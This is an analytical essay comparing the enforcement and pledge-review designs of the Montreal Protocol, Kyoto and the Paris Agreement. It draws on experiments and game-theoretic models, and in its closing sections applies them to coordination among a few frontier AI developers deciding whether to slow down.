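Barrett credits Montreal's success partly to its design. It covered rich and poor countries, its cuts were permanent, and it paid developing countries to comply. Above all, it had a credible trade threat. Parties had their own reason to enforce the trade ban, because otherwise CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Kyoto's threat to suspend emissions trading was weaker because some of the countries imposing it would have lost money. Barrett also accepts that conditions were "unusually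 favourable". CFC substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell them, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed their old one.

Sunstein attributes the protocols' different outcomes mainly to their costs and benefits, especially for the United States. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. It estimated that the benefits would still be $1,373 billion if the United States made the same cuts alone. The agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, but even a large error would not reverse the result. The United States had nothing to gain by cheating, and Downs and colleagues concede that punishment is unnecessary in that situation. The most influential studies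 of Kyoto found that the United States would lose overall even if every party complied.

This view explains why the United States pushed for one treaty and rejected the other. It also fits the evidence that many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the 1987 text required, which suggests the original 50 percent target was modest. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market after a 1978 ban.

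But the same estimates show why the United States needed other countries. Without any controls, the ozone layer would have shrunk by 50 percent by 2100. If only the United States had acted, it would still have shrunk by 49 percent, because developing countries' use of CFCs would have grown so much. With the treaty, the expected loss was 1.2 percent. India and China had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants for a problem that richer countries had caused, and both joined only after the 1990 agreement on the fund. European governments were also not eager at first, and Britain, home of the large CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted deep cuts until the late 1980s.

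Cheap substitutes and American self-interest explain how the Montreal Protocol started, but they are a weaker explanation of why nearly every country joined. The fund and the trade ban probably did more to bring countries in, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. Barrett's evidence that the trade ban worked as a threat is that the parties never had to impose it, but they also wouldn't have had to impose it if countries had been willing to join without the threat.

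He doubts that a Montreal-style trade ban would rescue a treaty like Kyoto. Nearly every product takes energy to make, so a fair ban would require very difficult calculations, and a cruder one could start a trade war. He suggested in 2008 that countries might control industrial greenhouse gases better through a separate treaty modelled on Montreal. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did something close to this in 2016, when they amended it in Kigali to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that had replaced CFCs and that Kyoto also limited. Industrialized countries have until 2036 to cut HFC consumption to 15 percent of a baseline, so it is too early to judge the result.

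### Changing the numbers

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through a procedure called an adjustment, without asking each national parliament to ratify the change. Expert panels report on the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties then try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

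In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the deadline for industrialized countries forward to 1 January 1996. This change took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The London changes had taken about eight months to take effect, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

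Adjustments can't add a new chemical. That requires an amendment, like the one for HFCs, which binds only the countries that accept it. The trade rules put pressure on the others by treating a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical.

Kyoto's targets were much harder to revise than Montreal's. Its first targets expired in 2012, and without new ones there would have been no ceiling, whereas Montreal's limits stay in force when talks on tighter ones fail. In December 2012, at a conference in Doha, the parties agreed on a second set of targets for 2013–2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to take new targets, the United States had never joined, and Canada was leaving. The countries that did take targets produced only about 15 percent of world emissions. The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of all parties, and it entered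 into force on 31 December 2020 (UNFCCC 2022), the day the second period ended. The new ceilings therefore had no legal force under the treaty for eight years, though many countries with targets had acted on them.

By then governments had replaced negotiated national targets with the self-set plans of the Paris Agreement. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett et al.) calls this the wrong lesson to take from Kyoto. It argues that Kyoto's incentives were the problem, and proposes industry-specific agreements under which countries that meet their obligations get access to trade.

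## The Paris Agreement: national pledges and five-yearly review

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, let each country choose its own emissions target. Kyoto's negotiated national targets had made that treaty slow to start and almost impossible to renew, and the change made Paris far easier to join. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years. By early 2025 it had 195 parties, and Iran was the only very large emitter outside it.

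### The five-year cycle

Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each country "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs). An NDC usually sets an emissions target about ten years ahead, so the plans due in 2025 run to 2035. Many developing countries divide theirs into an unconditional part and a conditional part, which they will carry out only if they receive foreign money or technology.

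Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Treaty drafters normally write "shall" for a legal duty, so many lawyers read "will" as an expectation, although the International Court of Justice came closer to treating it as a duty in its 2025 opinion. On the last day of the Paris talks, American officials noticed a "shall" in the sentence on rich countries' economy-wide targets. A binding duty would probably have needed approval from the US Senate, which had been hostile to Kyoto. The French hosts changed the word to "should" and had an official read out the change as a technical correction.

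Under Article 13, each country submits an inventory of its emissions every two years, along with the information needed to track progress on its NDC. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they are able to. Technical experts then review the reports, and other governments can question the country in an open session. The experts check whether the reporting follows the common rules, but they are not allowed to judge whether the target is good enough.

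Article 14 sets up the global stocktake, which first took place in 2023. Each stocktake comes two years before the next national pledges (NDCs) are due, and governments do not rate one another's performance in it.

Under Article 15, a committee of twelve experts follows up on individual countries. It can open a case on its own initiative when a country fails to submit an NDC or a compulsory report, but not when a country misses its emissions target. It can then talk to the government, help it find funding, recommend a plan of action or publish a finding that the document is missing.

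| Step | Article | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an NDC every five years | 4.2 and 4.9 | Yes |
| Take domestic measures aimed at achieving it | 4.2 | Yes as a duty of effort, though lawyers dispute how much it demands |
| Achieve the target | None | No |
| Go beyond the previous NDC | 4.3 | Disputed |
| Report emissions and progress | 13.7 | Yes, with leeway for the poorest countries |
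| Undergo expert review | 13.11 | Yes |
| Hold a stocktake every five years | 14 | Yes |
| Act on the stocktake's findings | 14.3 | No, the findings only "inform" the next NDCs |

Nearly all the firm duties are about paperwork. A government can meet every one of them while its emissions rise.

### Late plans and missing reports

Most countries submitted their 2035 NDCs late, although the duty to submit demands little of them. According to Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, only 13 of the 195 parties met the 10 February 2025 deadline, and the rest accounted for 83 percent of world emissions. Such delays were normal, according to an earlier IIED analysis cited in the institute's *Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time*, which found that countries had missed their climate deadlines and extensions more than half the time over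 the previous decade.

Most parties eventually submitted plans. China, Russia and Turkey announced targets at a UN summit in New York in September 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges*. By the end of that month, 60 parties with 63 percent of emissions had submitted or announced a target. By 31 August 2026 the UN had 127 new plans covering 154 parties, because the European Union files a single plan for itself and its 27 members. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the main decision at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey, puts the count at 167 parties by 18 November 2026. That was about 86 percent of the parties, with plans up to twenty-one months late.

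Reporting has gone a little worse. The first reports under the common rules were due at the end of 2024. Nearly two years later, the same draft counted 140 reports, 112 expert reviews, and 80 countries that had faced or were facing questions from other governments. Most countries submitted something even though no one could punish them for submitting nothing. Peer pressure seems to be enough to get governments to submit documents, though slowly.

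### The first stocktake and the plans that followed

The first stocktake ended at COP28 in Dubai in December 2023. Governments accepted that they were collectively off course. To keep warming to 1.5 °C, emissions would have to fall by 43 percent from 2019 levels by 2030 and by 60 percent by 2035. The existing NDCs would have cut them by about 2 percent by 2030. Governments called for tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate at which energy efficiency improves, and transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also asked countries to strengthen their 2030 targets, where necessary, by the end of 2024.

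Few of the later NDCs met the requests in the stocktake. *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief article by Tandon and Keating (2025), reported that about a third of the new plans backed moving away from fossil fuels and that 13 countries had updated their 2030 targets. The large emitters did less. None of the ten G20 members that had submitted or announced 2035 targets by late 2025 had strengthened its 2030 target, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

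Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group of climate research institutes, projects 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 if every government meets its 2030 and 2035 targets, the same figure as a year earlier. The group concludes that the 2035 round of pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook.

Two UN bodies measured the new plans in October 2026 and got seemingly inconsistent results. The climate secretariat reported that the plans would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent with the conditional parts. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) compared this with the 60 percent in the stocktake. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the cut at 11 to 15 percent, against a required 45 percent. The secretariat counted from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, when emissions were higher. UNEP also used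 a newer and easier path, which allows warming to pass 1.5 °C for some decades. By UNEP's more lenient measure, the pledges deliver between a quarter and a third of the required cut.

### Warming projections

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares projected emissions with where they should be. The table gives the report's projections of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, with Climate Action Tracker's for comparison.

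| Projection | Current policies | Full delivery of NDCs | NDCs plus net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 1.9 °C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7 °C | 2.6 °C | 1.9–2.1 °C |

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4 °C of warming, according to Dawn's coverage of UNEP's findings. The drafters at COP31 credited the parties with progress from "more than 4°C" to about 2.6 °C. That comparison is too generous, because the older figure projects where the world was heading, while 2.6 °C assumes that governments will do everything they have promised. The comparable figure today is 2.8 °C on UNEP's estimate. Projected warming has still fallen by more than a degree in a decade, which is a large drop.

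Recent changes in projected warming are mostly due to accounting. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1 °C of the 0.3 °C improvement in 2025 to a change in method, and projected that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1 °C. The projection for full delivery of the pledges then worsened in 2026 because the United States had left and UNEP revised past emissions upwards.

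Global emissions have not clearly peaked. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade they grew by 0.8 percent a year, down from 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2016. In the same decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, and 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

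### The United States leaves twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement. The three-year waiting period prevented him from giving formal notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The waiting period had already passed, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

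Under Biden, the United States promised to cut emissions to at least 61 percent below 2005 levels by 2035. It had cut them by 17 percent when the Trump administration abandoned the target, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). American emissions then rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power (The Straits Times' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action, UN chief warns*). Qazinform's *World 'very likely' to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade* reports UNEP's estimate that other countries would have to cut an extra two billion tonnes a year to make up for American emissions.

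The agreement has no penalties, so the United States faced none for leaving. The closest thing to one is a separate carbon charge that the European Union has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. That charge depends on how much carbon was emitted in making the product and whether the producer has already paid a carbon price, so an American steelmaker would owe the same if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

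The withdrawal also made the remaining parties look better. UNEP found that the gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies will achieve had narrowed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that UNEP had replaced the American pledge in its calculations with projections from current American policy. This removed the shortfall of one of the countries furthest from meeting its pledge. Without this change, the gap would have barely narrowed.

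No other country had left the agreement when the United States' second withdrawal took effect, although Argentina's government had considered it. Some countries stayed but weakened their pledges. In December 2020 Brazil kept its target of a 43 percent cut by 2030 but raised its estimate of emissions in 2005, the base year, which allowed it to emit roughly 400 million tonnes more in 2030 than under its original plan. It restored the original level in 2023. Mexico made a similar change in December 2020, and a Mexican court suspended the new plan in 2021. Both changes breached the principle of progression, if not any clear rule, by allowing higher emissions under the same percentage target.

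Other governments comply with the agreement's wording but do little more. New Zealand pledged to cut emissions by 50 percent by 2030, and then by 51 to 55 percent by 2035. Climate Action Tracker lists New Zealand and Canada, both still parties in good standing, alongside the United States as countries that are rolling back their climate policies "at a staggering level".

The Paris Agreement survived two withdrawals by the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. Kyoto's members had to make large concessions to keep their treaty alive after the United States refused to join. Under Paris, no country's target formally depends on an American one, so governments can carry on with their plans without renegotiating. But this looseness also left the remaining parties with nothing to withhold from the United States except their approval. The agreement depends on governments caring what others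 think of them, an assumption economists have since tested in laboratory games.

### Cheaper solar power and newer science

Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as forecast, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). In 2025, clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand, but only about 40 percent of the growth in its total energy demand.

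Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement lets a government strengthen its NDC at any time without asking anyone, which is simpler than even the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. But a Montreal adjustment binds every party, whereas under Paris each government has to decide for itself that cheaper solar panels justify a tougher target.

Most governments have kept the extra room that cheap technology gives them instead of pledging deeper cuts. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that China installs as much renewable energy as the rest of the world combined. But China has pledged to cut emissions by at least 7 percent by 2035, a target analysts consider easy. Governments have good reasons to promise less than they expect to achieve, since nobody rewards them for setting a bold target and critics will punish them for missing it. Cheap technology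 therefore tends to make existing pledges easier to meet before it leads to tougher ones.

New science has had more influence on the long-term goals. In Paris, governments invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to study 1.5 °C of warming. It reported in 2018 that CO2 emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming within that limit. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that most of the new NDCs are linked to a long-term net-zero target, usually for 2050. The secretariat's best estimate is that warming will be 1.7 to 2.3 °C if countries meet both their NDCs and their net-zero targets. The weakness of the 2050 targets is that the ministers who set them will have left office long before anyone can check whether they were met.

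UNEP concluded in 2026 that the world can no longer limit its overshoot of 1.5 °C to 0.1 °C. It therefore now measures the emissions gap against the path with the lowest overshoot still possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100 with about a 50 percent chance. This path requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is feasible. Full delivery of the NDCs, including their conditional parts, would leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035 against this path, compared with 25 billion against the path in the previous year's report. The difference comes from replacing the old path, which assumed cuts from 2020 that did not happen, rather than from stronger pledges.

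UNEP was right to update its emissions path, since a path that starts in the past can't guide future cuts. But if each country had its own share of a fixed total, a country that missed its cuts would now have to make up the difference. Under the Paris Agreement, all countries share responsibility for the excess emissions, and the updated path allows a higher peak temperature.

The second stocktake, in 2028, is the next chance to consider new evidence. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that the timing of the next IPCC report is uncertain, so governments could have to rely on old science for that review.

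### How much credit does Paris deserve?

Defenders of the agreement first point out that nearly every country has an NDC, whereas Kyoto's targets covered a shrinking group of countries. China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto, now publish plans, report on them and update them. Targets have risen in most rounds, and the world's expected warming has dropped by more than a degree. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and in spurring renewable energy and climate policy.

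Some of the Paris Agreement's influence is easy to trace. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the national climate law as inadequate, and the Paris temperature goal was central to its reasoning. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55 percent cut in emissions to 65 percent. A loose international promise led to a binding domestic one through a court that the treaty does not mention, though few countries have courts willing to do this.

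The critics reply that most pledges are close to what countries would have done anyway, which is the depth problem that Downs and colleagues described. Much of the evidence supports them. Russia and Turkey submitted targets in 2025 that looked less ambitious than the policies they already had. When a country's target would allow more emissions than its policies will produce, Climate Action Tracker bases its estimate on the policies instead. After these corrections, meeting every 2030 and 2035 target would lower warming by only 0.1 °C compared with current policies.

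Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies was 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6 °C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7 °C. It should have been falling if the small gap between pledges and policies were a sign that governments had brought their policies up to their pledges, as a defender could argue. The critics therefore have the stronger argument for the past five years, but their case is weaker for the years just after Paris, when the outlook improved most.

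The falling cost of clean technology makes it hard to tell how much the Paris Agreement has lowered warming projections. Solar panels were already getting much cheaper before 2015, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that includes energy companies, says clean technologies now spread because they are increasingly economical compared with fossil fuels. If that is the main cause, projections would have fallen without any agreement. But Paris may also have helped lower the cost by convincing investors that demand would last, and nobody has a good way to measure how much.

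The methods economists used to study Kyoto do not work for Paris, because almost every country joined within a few years, leaving no comparison group. The United States has since left, but it makes a poor comparison because the administration that withdrew also ordered coal plants to stay open, ended tax credits for solar and wind, and rolled back fuel-efficiency rules. US emissions would probably have risen in 2025 even if the country had not given notice to withdraw.

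UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. This is evidence that carbon prices and efficiency standards work, but it doesn't show how many of the policies governments adopted because of Paris. Other events also make the agreement's effect harder to judge. The Global Carbon Budget estimates that fossil-fuel emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, according to Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. The researchers attribute the drop to the growth of solar and wind power and to the conflict with Iran.

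## Experiments and models on promises, penalties and defection

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, but economists can run a small version of its pledge-and-review procedure in a laboratory, with review for some groups and not for others. They have also modelled why parties promise little, why some stay out, and when the threat of retaliation is enough to stop the rest from breaking their commitments.

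### Does review raise contributions or only promises?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the effect of review with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each member received €0.05 for every chip contributed, black or red. Black chips stood for cheap emission cuts and red chips for expensive ones, though the instructions never mentioned climate change. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the probability of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it had to contribute red ones to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

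The students proposed a group target (the median proposal won), announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, students also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on payments. Students gave the grades after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third.

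Targets and pledges were higher with review, but contributions hardly changed in two of the three versions. In the third, where grading came at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher than without review, and the average probability of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size, and the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

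Review raised contributions only indirectly. It led students to propose higher targets, students in groups with higher targets pledged more, and higher pledges led them to expect more of each other and contribute more. At the midpoint, students graded each other on contributions and ignored pledges. At the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution. Students also graded themselves more leniently in the final review, giving their own conduct an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave it 3.6. This suggests that parties who assess their own compliance may be too lenient.

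Free riders were the main reason groups failed. Barrett and Dannenberg counted students as free riders if they contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six groups that were certain to suffer the loss averaged 1.66 per group. Other members saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second stage. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend keeping review but combining it with other measures.

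### One number for everyone

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested whether people do better when they negotiate a common commitment. They recruited 500 people in Munich and put them in groups of four. Members could invest in a project that benefited the whole group, although each did better by investing nothing. In the main experiment, members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. They could join a three-minute negotiation or stay out.

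The groups negotiated in one of three ways. In the first, each member set an individual commitment, as under Paris. In the second, the members had to agree unanimously on a separate number for each of them, as governments tried to do for Kyoto. In the third, each member proposed one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. The table gives average commitments and investments as a percentage of what would have been best for the group.

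| What they negotiated | Commitment, enforced | Investment, enforced | Commitment, not enforced | Investment, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| A separate number for each, agreed by all | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for all | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

With individual commitments, people promised 65 percent when they could break their word and 40 percent when they could not, but the smaller, binding promises led to more investment. Under the common minimum, enforcement barely reduced promises, and it raised investment by 31 points, compared with 11 points under individual commitments.

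The lowest-proposal rule explains most of the difference. A negotiator who proposes a high minimum runs no risk of exploitation, since nobody has to invest more than anyone else who joined. If hers is the lowest proposal, raising it raises everyone's commitment, so she does best by proposing the level she wants everyone to meet. Groups that had to agree on a separate number for each member reached a deal only 43 percent of the time, because each member wanted the others to do more.

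In a further experiment, where all four members had the same wealth and gains, separate numbers did as well as the common minimum (58 and 57 percent). A single number therefore seems to help mainly by avoiding the argument over who should do more. Frontier developers would probably have that argument because they differ in money, chips and market position.

Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that if 192 countries negotiated under the lowest-proposal rule, some government would propose almost nothing. They therefore suggest starting with a small club of large emitters.

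A more realistic test produced a similar result, though with weaker statistical support. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022), 120 student delegates represented ten countries at six day-long conferences. At each conference, one committee negotiated individual national targets and the other a uniform carbon price. Average emission cuts for 2030–2050 were about 20 percent with the common price and 5 percent with individual targets, but the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. In 2030, both committees let emissions rise by about 8 percent.

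Support was also higher for the common carbon price, at 93 percent of countries against 80. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia traded their votes for a lower price. But the delegates in that committee had also been told that countries that stayed out would face a border tax on their exports, so part of the extra support may have come from this penalty.

### Naming and shaming

Shame is the main penalty under the Paris Agreement, and it can work through a government's own voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz ran survey experiments on national samples in the United States. Criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying with the agreement. The effect was strongest when the government had done part of what it promised, rather than nothing or everything. Even a government that had partly complied could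 weaken the effect by responding strategically. If these results hold elsewhere, shaming is less effective against governments that ignore their promises than against those that partly keep them.

Those experiments measured what voters thought a government should do, not what governments do. The evidence from people closer to the decisions covers only what they expect governments to do. David Victor, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed*, these experts judged that the countries with the boldest pledges, led by Europe, were the most likely to meet them. They did not expect the United States to meet its less ambitious pledge.

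In related work, the group found that naming and shaming was expected to work better in Europe than in the United States. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* quotes one of the researchers as saying that campaign groups and the media do it more effectively than official bodies. Trade measures could supplement it, but mainly people in rich countries with strong institutions considered them legitimate, while people elsewhere worried more that they would damage cooperation. Shaming therefore appears to work best on governments that already intended to comply.

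### Why self-set pledges attract more parties

Pledge-and-review can still be the better choice if a stricter arrangement would drive parties away. Harstad (2020) models this choice in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. A party's pledge, x, is the amount it cuts beyond what it would have done anyway, so x measures depth. With the model's constants set to one, a party's gain from the agreement is the sum of the others' pledges minus x²/2, so each extra unit it cuts reduces its gain by more than the last.

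Each party's pledge depends on w, the weight it gives to the other parties' gains. Under full bargaining, which Harstad uses to approximate Kyoto, countries make concessions on condition that others do too, and w is 1. When parties write their own pledges, w is lower, but it stays above zero because others may object and delay the deal. With n members, each pledges w × (n − 1), and parties are willing to stay in as long as n is no larger than 1 + 2/w.

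The formulas give these results for five possible members:

| Arrangement | Members | Pledge by each | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bargaining, nobody may stay out | 5 | 4 | 8 | – |
| Full bargaining, free to stay out | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Self-set pledges, w = ½ | 5 | 2 | 6 | – |

Full bargaining among all five parties would be best, but it doesn't last if parties can leave. A party that left would get 12 from the four that remained, instead of the 8 it gets by staying. A second party would then leave, and only three would stay. With self-set pledges, each party promises half as much as it would under full bargaining among all five, but none gains by leaving. The pledges total 10, compared with 6 under the three-member deal.

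Harstad argues that this explains the change from Kyoto to Paris, because more countries had become important emitters and fewer were committed to join whatever the rules. His calculation implies that w must be as low as about 1/97 to keep 195 countries in. Five developers would need only w = ½, so they could ask far more of each other than the Paris parties do. Looser terms would not benefit them once all five had joined. At w = ¼, each would pledge 1 and gain 3.5.

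The model's case for self-set pledges is weaker than its prediction about membership. In a related model, Eichner and Schopf (2021), *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, also found a large coalition under Paris and a small one under Kyoto, but in a large set of economies Kyoto left every party at least as well off as Paris did. Harstad notes that his result on the size of individual pledges depends on the functional forms he chose. In the 2018 version of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, he adds that benefits reserved for members, such as trade privileges, would let a group choose stricter terms without losing too many members.

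In Harstad's model, as in that of Downs and colleagues, shallower pledges are easier to keep. Compliance in Harstad's model is also harder to sustain when others are less likely to detect a defection or would punish it for a shorter time.

### Five developers deciding whether to slow down

A simpler example shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose five frontier developers each decide whether to slow down. A developer that slows down loses 10 in revenue and competitive position, but the lower risk of disaster makes each of the five, itself included, better off by 3.

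| Number that slow | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A developer loses 7 by slowing, whatever the others do. If each considers only its own payoff in a single round, nobody slows and all get 0, although all would get 5 if they all slowed.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies what parties can achieve when no outside body can enforce their agreement. In one common version of the problem, parties first decide openly whether to join a coalition, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Among the five developers here, a coalition of four is stable. Its members slow down and get 2 each. If one left, the other three would lose 1 each by continuing to slow down, so they would stop, and the one that left would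 get 0 instead of 2. A coalition of all five is unstable because the other four would keep slowing down if one left, and the one that left would get 12 instead of 5. Barrett finds that such agreements achieve little in large groups.

The threat of collapse deters members from leaving openly, but not from cheating in secret. If one of the four secretly keeps training, it gets 9 instead of 2, and the three honest members each lose 1.

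Secret cheating can still fail to pay if the developers meet again and again. Suppose all five slow down in every period, and cooperation ends for good once they discover a defection. With δ again as the weight on the next period, complying for ever is worth 5/(1 − δ). A defector that the others discover after one period gets 12 once and then nothing, so complying pays if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, which means δ ≥ 7/12, or about 0.58.

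This is the condition from Downs and colleagues with permanent punishment. If discovery takes m periods, the defector collects 12 in each, and the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ 7/12. When m is 5, δ must be at least 0.90.

With a period of one year, the minimum weight on next year is:

| Time until the others see a defection | Minimum weight on next year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 0.58 |
| 2 years | 0.76 |
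| 5 years | 0.90 |

Even a patient company may put a low weight on next year's payoffs if it thinks the race could end soon. If it sees a 20 percent chance each year that the race will end, perhaps because one company has pulled too far ahead to catch, that weight is at most 0.8. Cooperation then holds only if the others would discover a defection within about 2.4 years, or within about nine months if the chance is 50 percent. A five-year review cycle like the Paris Agreement's would be far too slow if nobody checked between reviews.

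Developers can check compliance often without rewriting their commitments as often. In Harstad's model, a party that invests in cleaner technology expects the others to demand more of it in the next round, so very short commitment periods discourage investment. Very long ones leave the pledges out of date. An AI company might similarly hesitate to invest in cheaper safeguards if doing so would quickly lead to stricter demands. Monthly checks on commitments that last a year or more would avoid much of this problem.

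The example assumes that the developers are identical, know each other's payoffs, never mistake an honest company for a cheat, and are playing a game with no known last round. The least realistic assumption is probably that the four honest developers would really stop after a defection. Each would get 0 by stopping and 2 by carrying on without the defector. If the defector expects them to carry on, it expects to collect 12 in every period and will not comply, however patient it is. Barrett's second model deals with this problem by allowing only punishments that the parties would not want to call off when the time came.

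### “I will if you will”

A conditional commitment states in advance how a party will respond to the others. If each of the five developers promises to slow only if the other four do, one refusal leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. Each developer then chooses between 5 and 0, so all five should agree. If each requires only three others to slow, one developer can stay out and get 12 while the rest slow. The stricter condition is better if the developers can keep to it, but a single holdout can block the deal, and the other four would again be tempted to go ahead without that developer.

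The common minimum in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment was a conditional commitment, because nobody who joined had to do more than the others who joined. Russia's promise to respect the New START limits only as long as the United States does is also conditional. Parties can also make matching commitments, in which each promises to cut more as the others cut more. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models these for climate policy and describes the model as a first step and a proof of concept. Countries in the model decide everything at once, so they can't respond to what others actually do.

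Conditional commitments need a shared measure, because "if you slow" means little when each company defines slowing for itself. Each company also has to find out quickly whether the others have complied. All the promises must take effect at the same time, or each company may wait for the others to move. A developer must also be ready to resume work when the condition fails. If it has promised its staff or the public that it will stay slow regardless, rivals have less reason to reciprocate.

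### From students and states to a few companies

The laboratory groups of four or five people are closer in size to a handful of frontier developers than to 195 countries, which is the best reason to apply these results to AI. In most other respects, cooperation was probably easier in the laboratory. Players in both experiments knew the payoffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students saw every contribution exactly, whereas AI companies can't see each other's training runs.

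The students also played for small sums, about €20 on average in Munich. Under a common minimum without enforcement, they still invested 52 percent of the best level, although theory predicts that purely selfish players would invest nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that many people dislike breaking a promise. A company's managers may feel the same reluctance, but they also answer to investors, and none of these experiments tested decisions made under that pressure.

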